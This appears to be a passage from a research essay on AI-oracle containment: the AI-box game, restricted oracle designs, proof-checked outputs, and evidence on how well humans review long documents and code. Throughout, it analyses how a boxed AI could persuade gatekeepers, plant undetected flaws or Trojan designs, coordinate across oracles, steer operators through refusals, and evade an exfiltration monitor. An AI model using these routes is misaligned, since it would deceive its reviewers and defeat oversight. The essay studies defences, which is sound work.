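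Russell Wallace, who beat Yudkowsky in one of the expensive games, had a different experience. According to the RationalWiki article, he took the question of release seriously throughout but was never on the verge of letting the AI out.

When asked afterwards whether he still stood by the release, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought he did not, and that it had been more like a phase than a momentary lapse. The obvious precaution is to delay the decision, but the game cannot test this. Under the 2002 rules, if a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed and carry on talking. A laboratory can take a real week, during which its staff sleep, talk to colleagues and don't hear from the oracle.

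Longer conversations may also put gatekeepers at greater risk of giving in. Datawitch found the game exhausting and gave in well after the two-hour minimum. Under the rules, the AI player can't lose while the gatekeeper is still willing to talk, and Tuxedage thought he might have beaten Alexei if Alexei had been free to stay longer. These accounts give some support to the 2012 advice against long conversations with no set purpose. But nobody has compared short games with long ones, and gatekeepers who stay longer may be the ones who were already wavering.

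### Human players and machine players

The usual reply to sceptics is that human players are much weaker than the AI they represent. Datawitch notes that the AI player is not superintelligent, has a few hours instead of months, and can leave only if the gatekeeper agrees. If an ordinary person sometimes wins under these conditions, a far more capable system ought to win more often. Datawitch calls this "at least weak evidence".

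Whether it follows depends on why the gatekeepers gave in. If they yielded to something that would also move a real operator, a better persuader should do better. But they may have yielded because they knew they were only talking to a housemate and nothing bad would happen. A real operator doesn't have that reason, so in that case the wins wouldn't be evidence that a stronger player could persuade one. Because of the secrecy rule, both explanations remain possible for most of the wins.

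One sceptical commenter offered to play gatekeeper and stake $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player with better than a 1-in-11 chance of winning, or about 9%, would profit on average. A lack of takers would suggest that few people believe they have that chance, but it might also reflect how unpleasant the AI's part is. Both Yudkowsky and Tuxedage found it distressing, and Tuxedage raised his price to $3,000 a game plus another $3,000 for a win, hoping that nobody would pay.

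Language models do not have that problem, and people have begun to use them for both parts. In one set of trials from October 2025, Anthropic's model Claude played both a superintelligence that wants to get out and a safety researcher talking to it. In its private reasoning before the conversation, the model playing the researcher inferred that it was probably playing a human whom an AI was trying to manipulate. Such a game tests a model that has recognised the exercise, and it is hard to see what a laboratory could learn from it about its human staff. A model playing the AI against a human gatekeeper would be more informative. For persuasion in general, controlled trials with many participants and a comparison group already provide better evidence than the game.

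### How far the game is from reading a recommendation

An oracle that writes safety recommendations doesn't have to ask anyone to release it, but Yudkowsky excluded escape through accepted designs from the game. If the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device (a machine that builds things molecule by molecule), the AI player still hasn't won, even if a real AI could obviously use the device to escape. The rule keeps the game focused on whether a person will consciously change a decision, but it also lets a gatekeeper win after adopting a dangerous design.

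Something like this happened in a later game. The AI player ran out of time after two hours and 20 minutes and lost. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to hospital databases and released imaginary nanobots that the AI had designed into the atmosphere, after the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers had checked them.

Readers of that report disagreed about how worried to be. One thought that a capable AI could easily put a small loophole into such a design and that people would miss it. Another replied that "I figure this should be pretty easy to do" is not a convincing argument, and that engineers have a long history of analysing blueprints. This is close to the disagreement about safety recommendations, which the game can't resolve because there was no actual design to check.

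The rules about testing make the game even less like a laboratory. The AI player dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has provided one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that the cure killed the patients. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper sees when inspecting the AI's source code. Yudkowsky assumed an AI advanced enough to rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts, so this may be a fair model of one extreme case. But a laboratory that tests a recommended design with instruments the oracle didn't supply gets information that a gatekeeper in the game can't.

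Control over the facts may have affected the result of one game. Alexei worried that an AI player who controlled the facts could invent a background story that made release the right choice, such as that the AI's builders had taken extraordinary care over safety. Tuxedage agreed to let him decide the facts instead, and Alexei won. Alexei thought he would have lost under the original rule. Tuxedage had expected the change to make only a marginal difference and blamed his defeat mainly on misjudging his opponent, and one game isn't enough to tell who was right.

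A gatekeeper also has nothing to gain from the AI and can win by refusing everything. An operator who did the same might as well not have built the oracle, as a user called Decivre pointed out in Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*. People who only want to keep an AI confined can store it on a hard drive and never run it. In this respect the game is easier than the real task, since operators have to accept some recommendations and can't protect themselves by deciding in advance to refuse.

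In the same thread, a user called Arenamontanus suggested sending the AI's answers to somebody other than the person asking the questions. A person who only receives a document is under less pressure to keep a conversation going, though the document can still mislead them.

### Committees and Trojan Horses

The 2002 rules allow only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends or make the AI talk to an imaginary committee. Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few succeed. A prisoner would have to convince a system in which guards check one another and face penalties for disloyalty, which can be much harder than convincing one person. He didn't think this proved that a group could contain a superintelligence. He thought somebody should properly test whether an AI can persuade a group to release it, and publish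 the results.

Yudkowsky had listed committee games among the possible variants. In one, the AI must convince all or most of several gatekeepers. In another, each gatekeeper is able to release the AI alone but is allowed to do so only jointly with the others, and the AI can talk to any of them secretly. He also suggested a version in which the AI wins if a gatekeeper accepts a "Trojan Horse gift", something that looks useful but lets the AI escape. A third party would read the conversation and decide whether this had happened. He said he didn't have time to run anything so complicated.

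In July 2002, Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2012 paper on oracles, raised the idea of a gatekeeper committee on the mailing list and considered trying it with his gaming group. He worried it might be too easy, because in their last session the group had accepted a proposal from a posthuman character with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky was interested in the results but asked Sandberg to label them as role-playing, in which both sides should have a fair chance of winning, and he expected such a game would have to allow a Trojan Horse. It is unclear whether Sandberg's group ever played it. Every game in the table had a single gatekeeper and the original condition for winning.

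The Trojan Horse version most closely resembles an oracle's safety recommendation, but the judge would have to know whether the gift was really harmful. If the gift is an imaginary cure or device, the judge can only consult the players' story. A better game would give reviewers real technical proposals, some sound and some with a flaw that the AI player had planted and disclosed to the judge in advance. Reviewers could run tests whose results neither side controlled. The judge would count both false acceptances (approvals of wrong or harmful answers) and rejections of sound proposals, so that a reviewer who refused everything would do badly.

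## Oracles limited to short, unread or machine-checked answers

A gatekeeper in the AI-box game has to withstand whatever the AI player types. A laboratory can instead filter an oracle's output, passing on to its operators only the answers, or parts of answers, that meet a fixed rule or pass a check. The 2012 advice to throttle an oracle's output was a loose version of this, and later writers worked out stricter ones.

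### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose among answers that people have approved. The operators draw up a list *L* of permitted answers and make sure that none of them could lead to the oracle's release. The oracle picks one, the operators act on it, and they reward the oracle once they know the outcome. If *L* is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week, the reward could be

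R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. The best performer earns the oracle 1 and the worst earns it 0.

Even an oracle trying to escape can't give an answer that would release it, because the list of allowed answers doesn't include one. The operators therefore have to know that every answer on the list is harmless, which is plausible for company names but much less so for free text. For free text, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but they don't explain how to make the estimate.

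Splitting a long answer between oracles can defeat a limit on answer length. Suppose the operators are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle picks from 32 messages that the operators consider safe, but nobody has examined the 1,024 possible pairs. If one of those pairs would lead the operators to release both oracles, each oracle has a reason to supply its half.

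The remedy is to check and reward the first half before starting the second oracle. Suppose the 1,024 answers are research projects, sorted into 32 fields of 32 projects each. If the operators can check the field before they ask about the project, they can reward the first oracle right away, and it has nothing to gain from the second one's answer. But if they can judge the field only by funding the project, they have to run both oracles before they can reward either.

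A single oracle that optimizes for later rewards could do the same over a series of questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require an episodic reward, which depends only on the oracle's next answer. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the designs, a reader asked whether this simply assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its reward and can train it one episode at a time, so in theory they can make the reward episodic. But training might produce a system that pursues a goal other than its reward, and the design would not stop that system from planning across questions.

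People's reaction to an answer can also change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer that would have been best if the oracle had given none is still best after it has answered. A laboratory could reasonably ask which of five existing monitors will miss the fewest attacks in a test it will run whatever the answer. It should be warier of asking which of five research directions will succeed if it plans to assign staff based on the answer.

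### Answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle can write as much as it likes, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. The operators ask for some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle outputs an answer o. Usually the operators end the episode with a reward of zero, switch the oracle off and then read the answer. Occasionally, say once in a hundred questions, a random event E hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system keeps the hidden answer, waits for the true value of F and scores the oracle by how close it came. The reward is

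R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose average is highest when a forecaster reports what it really expects. A common choice is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)².

The oracle's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its expected score when one happens. It has no influence over the probability, so it can only improve the score. With squared error, the expected penalty after an erasure is

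Var(F|E) + (o − E(F|E))²

where E(F|E) is the expected value of F given an erasure and Var(F|E) measures how widely F varies around that value. Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o can't affect either quantity. The penalty is therefore smallest when o = E(F|E), the value to expect in a world where nobody sees the answer. A message that would talk the operators into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because they read it only in the cases where the reward is zero.

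Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0 when the forecast was hidden. When it was public, their profits followed the rule from the earlier example, in which a forecast partly confirms itself. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error in those episodes fell to zero.

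The trained network forecasts what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing that figure makes the profit 1.3 times the forecast, so the mean squared error on public forecasts should level off at about 19. The network had no means of manipulating anybody, so the experiment illustrates the formula but doesn't test safety. It also shows that users give up an accurate forecast of the world in which they have read the answer.

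After an erasure the operators have no answer and will be tempted to ask another oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid. If the first oracle expects people to consult a second one, its best answer describes a world that the second oracle has influenced. A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested that each oracle could assume all later answers will also go unread. Armstrong objected that the oracle would then be describing a very strange world. With a 1% chance of erasure, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million, and the person asking would probably be frustrated and behave oddly.

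Another reader raised a problem about oracles that reason alike. An oracle might conclude that if it gives a dangerous answer, similar oracles have probably already done so, and that one of them may be free and about to release it. Giving the dangerous answer would then raise the oracle's estimate of its chance of release, even though the answer wouldn't cause the release. This worry applies only to very capable systems, but the reward formula doesn't rule it out.

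### Whether either design could deliver a long recommendation

A forty-page recommendation has perhaps 100,000 characters. English carries roughly one bit per character, so a low-bandwidth oracle would need about 20,000 five-bit answers to write it, and the operators would have to verify each answer before asking for the next. In practice, such an oracle could only choose among documents that people had written. A laboratory with 32 proposals and the staff to try one might still find that valuable, but the oracle could steer it towards a flawed proposal.

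The counterfactual oracle has no limit on length, and operators can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores. But an automatic system must be able to score an answer that no person has read. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

A laboratory could use this method to ask how many planted attacks a monitor it had designed will miss, and then run the monitor after an erasure to find out. It could not safely ask for a new AI design, because the scoring system would have to build and run an AI that nobody had inspected. The oracle would also regain its influence over the world, since its hidden answer would determine what the scoring system built. This kind of oracle seems best suited to making many narrow predictions about plans that people have written themselves.

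### Predicting the paper that researchers would have written

A laboratory can get a long text from a counterfactual oracle by asking it to predict one. For example, it might ask what its safety team's report will contain a year from now. After an erasure, the team spends the year writing the report, and a program compares it with the prediction. In the other cases, the laboratory reads the prediction immediately and saves a year. The oracle has no reason to choose words for their effect on the reader, because its best answer is whatever the team would have written without help. For the same reason, the prediction contains only what the team could have worked out itself.

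Developers first train language models on a similar task, predicting the next piece of a text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people could safely use such a model to predict research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The paper treats a prompt as an observation. If the prompt is a document's title, for example, the model takes it as given that the document exists and predicts what the rest of it probably contains.

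Hubinger and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, now an old model. When the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also labelled the document a technical report from ARC (the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote an introduction that said the report would present a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this result doesn't show whether the text was the model's best attempt at a solution, since a prompt can specify only that a document claims to solve the problem.

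Asking for a paper from 2050 may not help either. The model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same text with an earlier date. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that it treated text about the future as fiction. They suggested labelling all training documents with their true dates and web addresses, so that operators could request text from a particular site on a future date.

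Their main objection to predicted papers is that a hostile AI might have written the paper being predicted. In 1990, the players of an exceptionally strong chess game would most likely have been people, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been computers. Similarly, a model asked for a full solution to alignment may infer that no human team could have produced one so soon, and that the most likely author is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers.

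Suppose the model assigns a 0.1% chance to people publishing a full solution next year and a 0.2% chance to a hostile AI publishing a convincing fake. If the prompt establishes that a solution has appeared, the probability that the hostile AI wrote it is two-thirds. Suppose the operators instead ask for a better test for one known fault, which people have a 50% chance of publishing, and the hostile AI's chance stays at 0.2%. The probability that the hostile AI wrote the test is then about 0.4%. These invented numbers illustrate why ambitious requests are more dangerous.

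An operator could therefore read manipulative text from a predictor that has no goal of manipulating anyone. The predictor wouldn't have to be superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who is doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence, and whose advice nobody should therefore trust. A weak imitation would presumably also be a weak theory, and experts might see through it, but the operators would then be relying on expert review again. The counterfactual design doesn't remove this danger, because it hides only the oracle's own answer and the predicted world can contain other AIs.

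Hubinger and colleagues still consider careful prompting the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from language models, as long as the prompts steer the model towards predicting human authors. They admit that otherwise the method is safe only when the predicted future would have been safe anyway. Human authors are also getting harder to specify. An accurate prediction of the mathematics that appeared online in October 2026 would have included what OpenAI's model wrote.

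### An oracle that may only prove theorems

In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky arrives at his design through an unfinished dialogue in which Alice proposes ways to restrict an AI and Bob looks for flaws in them. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then limits its answers to a few bits, then asks it which of two policies would better protect the world. Bob replies that even this answer could steer people towards a future hostile AI, and that they would have no way to tell.

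In Alice's last proposal, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation for most of mathematics. A checking program reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid or 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work.

The checker returns a 1 only if it receives a valid proof of the theorem. The AI can deliberately fail to provide one for its own reasons, but it can't affect whether a proof exists, and it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the checker has a bug. No person reads the proof, so its wording can't persuade anybody.

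Bob complains that the machine is now useless for the purpose. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and says that its researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they want and that most of their work is thinking up theorems. He thinks that if Alice's machine had always been available, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by only a week or a month.

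Alice then asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too, such as an outline for an AI that builds trustworthy successors. Bob fears that the outline would contain some trick that later lets the AI take over. The checker could confirm every line of the proof without detecting the trick, because it would be in the choice of what to prove.

Bob's estimate of a week or a month is Yudkowsky's judgement about one research programme. Such a machine is more useful to engineers who build ordinary software, since they can often state what a program must never do. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* suggests that mathematical oracles could help prove that other parts of an AI system function correctly. It also warns that a more general AI could exploit flaws in such tools to manipulate their users. Such proofs could strengthen the box around an oracle, but they wouldn't show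 how to build a friendly AI.

### Getting a design out one bit at a time

Alice's checker can report that a design with certain properties exists, but the operators also want the design itself. They can extract it without giving the AI a choice by specifying the shortest design with those properties and, if several are equally short, the first in alphabetical order, so that only one design fits. They then ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether any design with the properties has fewer than 500 bits, or whether one of the shortest begins with a 0. For a design of about 1,000 bits, finding the length takes about ten questions, and reading off the bits takes about a thousand more.

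The AI can justify a "yes" by showing the checker a design that fits. A "no" is harder to justify because the AI has to show that no such design exists, and an ordinary proof of that could be far too long to check. In an interactive proof, the checker instead asks random questions that the AI can answer reliably only if its claim is true.

A colour-blind man can use the same idea to check a friend's claim that two otherwise identical socks differ in colour. He puts the socks behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether he did. If the socks are the same colour, she can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Computer scientists have proved that a checker with modest computing power can use interactive proofs to verify the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory,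 however long it took. In principle this covers the questions about designs, although nobody knows how much extra work the AI would have to do to supply the proofs.

An AI could still steer people by refusing to answer. Operators who get no answer about design A may move on to design B, and a well-chosen series of refusals might lead them to the plan the AI prefers. Operators can fix the order of their questions beforehand, release answers only at set times so that delays convey no information, and stop using an AI that fails on problems other AIs can solve. These precautions work less well when nobody can tell how hard a question is.

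The method also requires an exact specification. Engineers can write one for a program that sorts a list, but nobody has written one for an AI that doesn't harm people. If the specification leaves something out, the one design that fits may be dangerous. The AI will not have chosen that danger, so the method protects well against manipulation but not against the operators' own mistakes.

### What a proof checker settled in October 2026

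On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The release resembles Alice's looser proposal more than her strict one, because people read the manuscripts as well as the checker's verdicts.

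A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, though Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but that counts only the faults found within a day.

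Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This filter would have held back more than half of the main results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worried about the ones without a Lean proof.

A Lean proof does not make a result valuable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. People also have to judge how the published results were selected. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results that it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland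 wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against expert opinion. They suggested that the model poses problems itself. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this, Infobae reports. If the mathematicians are right, the model can suggest theorems, a freedom that Bob refused to allow, although nobody has reported signs that it misused this freedom.

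### Whether the checked proof matches the text

A valid Lean proof can also differ from the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a small example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the user's proof is still wrong.

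This happens because the AI keeps revising its Lean version until the checker accepts it. Nothing in that process compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof is not one of the 722 manuscripts. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean version also differ in a bound on pressure and in the argument for it.

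They do not claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters more for a safety recommendation, because engineers would build from the text and might rely on an intermediate claim that Lean never checked. An oracle trying to mislead them could put its false claims there, and the valid certificate would make the whole document more convincing.

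Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone then has to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can do. That result is about resolving ambiguities in every possible text, so it doesn't rule out a careful translation of a particular one.

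All of these examples depend on the theorem meaning the same in Lean as in English. Lean can't check that, and it would also accept a theory that defined harm as physical injury. If an oracle claims that a monitor detects every attempt to copy a model out of the laboratory, the Lean version might count only transfers of more than one gigabyte, so the theorem wouldn't cover an AI that sent itself out in smaller pieces. A checker still saves reviewers a great deal of work, because they can concentrate on the theorem and its definitions instead of the steps of the proof. It's safer still if they write the definitions before the oracle starts.

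Some results reach human reviewers without that help. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. It has not published the proof, which is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

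## How well people review long technical documents

The physicists reading the Yang-Mills proof know that it may contain mistakes, but nobody knows how many they would find. Medical researchers have measured this ability by planting errors in scientific papers, sending the papers to reviewers and counting how many errors they report. Studies of code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before adding them to a program, provide more evidence about the length of the material and the time spent reviewing it. Most of the errors in these studies were not designed to get past the reader, so reviewers would probably do worse against an oracle that was trying to mislead them.

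### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two of the eight on average. Smith, the editor of the *BMJ*, reported in his editorial *Peer review* (1997) that nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none.

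The study also tested two proposed improvements. Some reviewers received the paper without its authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Neither measure affected how many weaknesses they found. One group did not know it was in a study, so it is less likely that the low scores came from people putting little effort into an exercise.

A larger trial gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They most often noticed a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper reported that error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who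 didn't reject it.

These scores may understate how useful the reviewers were. An earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), notes that some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject a paper. The papers were also outside the reviewers' fields. On the second paper, reviewers without training found on average only 2.13 of the nine major errors, but 76% of them still correctly recommended rejecting it.

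If a document contains nine errors and a reviewer has a 24% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is about 92%. If a safety recommendation had only one serious flaw, the chance of noticing it would be 24%. A reviewer is therefore likely to notice errors in a careless author's work, but would probably miss a single flaw that an oracle planted in otherwise excellent work.

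### Training and checklists

Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a day-long workshop, another a self-study package, and a third no training. On the next paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the self-study group 3.14, and the untrained group 2.13. Six months after the training, the benefit was no longer apparent. Most workshop attendees had expected their reviews to improve.

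Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence, combined ten trials of reviewer training in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* and concluded that training may do little or nothing to improve the quality of reviews. Its evidence on error detection came from a single trial, apparently the same one, and Cochrane had low confidence in the result.

More specific help may work better. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested an online tool that takes reviewers through a checklist for reports of medical trials. The 119 users had never reviewed such a report. They correctly judged an average of 6.39 of nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the main outcome, compared with 5.03 for the usual review process. But Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to use checklists made little or no difference to how complete the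 published reports were, so taking reviewers through a checklist is presumably more effective than reminding them to use one.

A laboratory could write a similar checklist for safety recommendations, with questions about how the attacks in the tests were chosen or which trials the author left out. The checklist would help most with faults people have already thought of, and an oracle that had read it would also be able to identify which questions were missing.

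### Longer changes and missed faults in code

Programmers usually submit code for review as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to one or more files. The common advice is to keep it small. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes two studies that found reviews less effective on larger changes, as well as Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large.

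Another popular rule is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once. It comes from a vendor's figures, published by CMCrossroads as the largest case study of code review ever. Reviewers reported far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200 lines. But Conley pointed out on his blog that this could happen if reviewers find defects at a steady rate for about an hour and then slow down.

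Suppose new code has 50 defects per thousand lines and a reviewer finds ten in an hour, then stops. The reviewer finds all ten defects in a 200-line change, but only ten of the 40 in an 800-line change. The number found per thousand lines falls from 50 to 12.5, even though the reviewer is no worse at reading code. If reviews work this way, the rule should limit the amount of reading per hour of attention, and dividing a long document into short sections won't help unless reviewers also get more time.

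An experiment gives this interpretation some support. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), 28 developers reviewed code changes either whole or divided into coherent parts. Dividing the changes led to fewer false alarms but didn't help developers find more defects. With so few participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in defects found.

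The largest study partly contradicts the advice to keep changes small. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and checked which files later needed bug fixes. The rate of later fixes was lowest for pull requests of around ten files and higher for both very small and very large ones. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. Still, each additional file reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. If that effect compounds, ten more files cut the odds by about 60%.

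*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) looked at faults that somebody might exploit, which makes it more relevant to a planted flaw. It compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. The strongest predictor was the number of directories a change touched, and reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when there were more of them. Reviewers did better when they took longer and when they had often reviewed the same file before, but their overall reviewing experience made no difference. An oracle's operators would seldom have that familiarity with a new design, because it has no earlier versions to read.

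### A company that doubled its output

AI systems can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double the number of pull requests they merged into the code. Ten months later, output per developer was 2.09 times the baseline, and the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

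The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more detailed reviewing in total, but the number without one rose from 61 to about 245.

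The company's usual measures showed no problems. It merged the same share of pull requests as before, and slightly fewer of them, as a share, were reverts, which undo an earlier change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out other harms.

The flat merge rate is very weak evidence, because reviewers who approve everything also produce a steady merge rate. The revert rate is more informative, but it counts only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reverting the change. Suppose two companies each merge 1,000 changes a month and later revert ten of them. Both have a revert rate of 1%, even if those ten were the only bad changes at one company and the other has 50 more that nobody has discovered.

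So a flat revert rate is fairly reassuring about crashes and other faults that show up within days. The rate would also be flat if the AI reviewers were as good as the people they replaced, but the study did not test whether they were. It offers almost no reassurance about a flaw that an oracle chose because it would stay hidden, such as a monitor that fails only on a kind of attack nobody has tried yet.

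### Fatigue, lack of time and trust in machines

Reviewers can miss an error because they are tired, because the document is too long for the time they have, or because they rely too much on a machine, a tendency called automation bias. These causes are worth separating because a rested reviewer with enough time may still trust the machine too much.

Fatigue should make people miss more errors towards the end of a document. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 people a code change to review, spread over five files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. For about half of them, those two files were swapped. One bug left some customers without a discount promised in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), but when its file came last, only 18 of 50 did (36%). The other bug was found by 52% of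 people when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

Participants in this experiment had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. Most thought that a bug's position hadn't affected whether they found it. Each file had at most 63 lines, so exhaustion probably doesn't explain the result. Participants may have had trouble keeping earlier files in mind, or just wanted to finish. Position had a much smaller effect in the pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied, where 56.7% of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position. Neither study measured tiredness, so the evidence that later material gets less scrutiny is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

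The evidence for a shortage of time is better. At the company that doubled its output, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment, as one would expect if reviewers had a fixed number of hours for careful reading. The Chromium OS study also found that longer reviews caught more security defects.

More time doesn't always help. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the time people spent on the review didn't predict whether they found either bug. In the *BMJ* trial, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper with or without training, but the trained ones found more errors for a short period after the training. People may also take longer because a document confuses them, which would weaken any link between time and success.

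Automation bias is the hardest of the three to identify in these studies. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with an AI's help closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted requests from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for purely human work. This looks like too much trust in the AI, but it might also reflect the kind of task these contributors give to an AI.

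Other results suggest the opposite. He and his colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI work were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, took about 20% longer to merge after that review began, and received about 9% more comments. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that work from four of five coding agents drew more comments than human work, though people merged it faster.

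*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates at 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to receive a human review than those without. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it may have more to do with who submits AI-written code than with how reviewers treat it. But human comments per thousand lines were declining.

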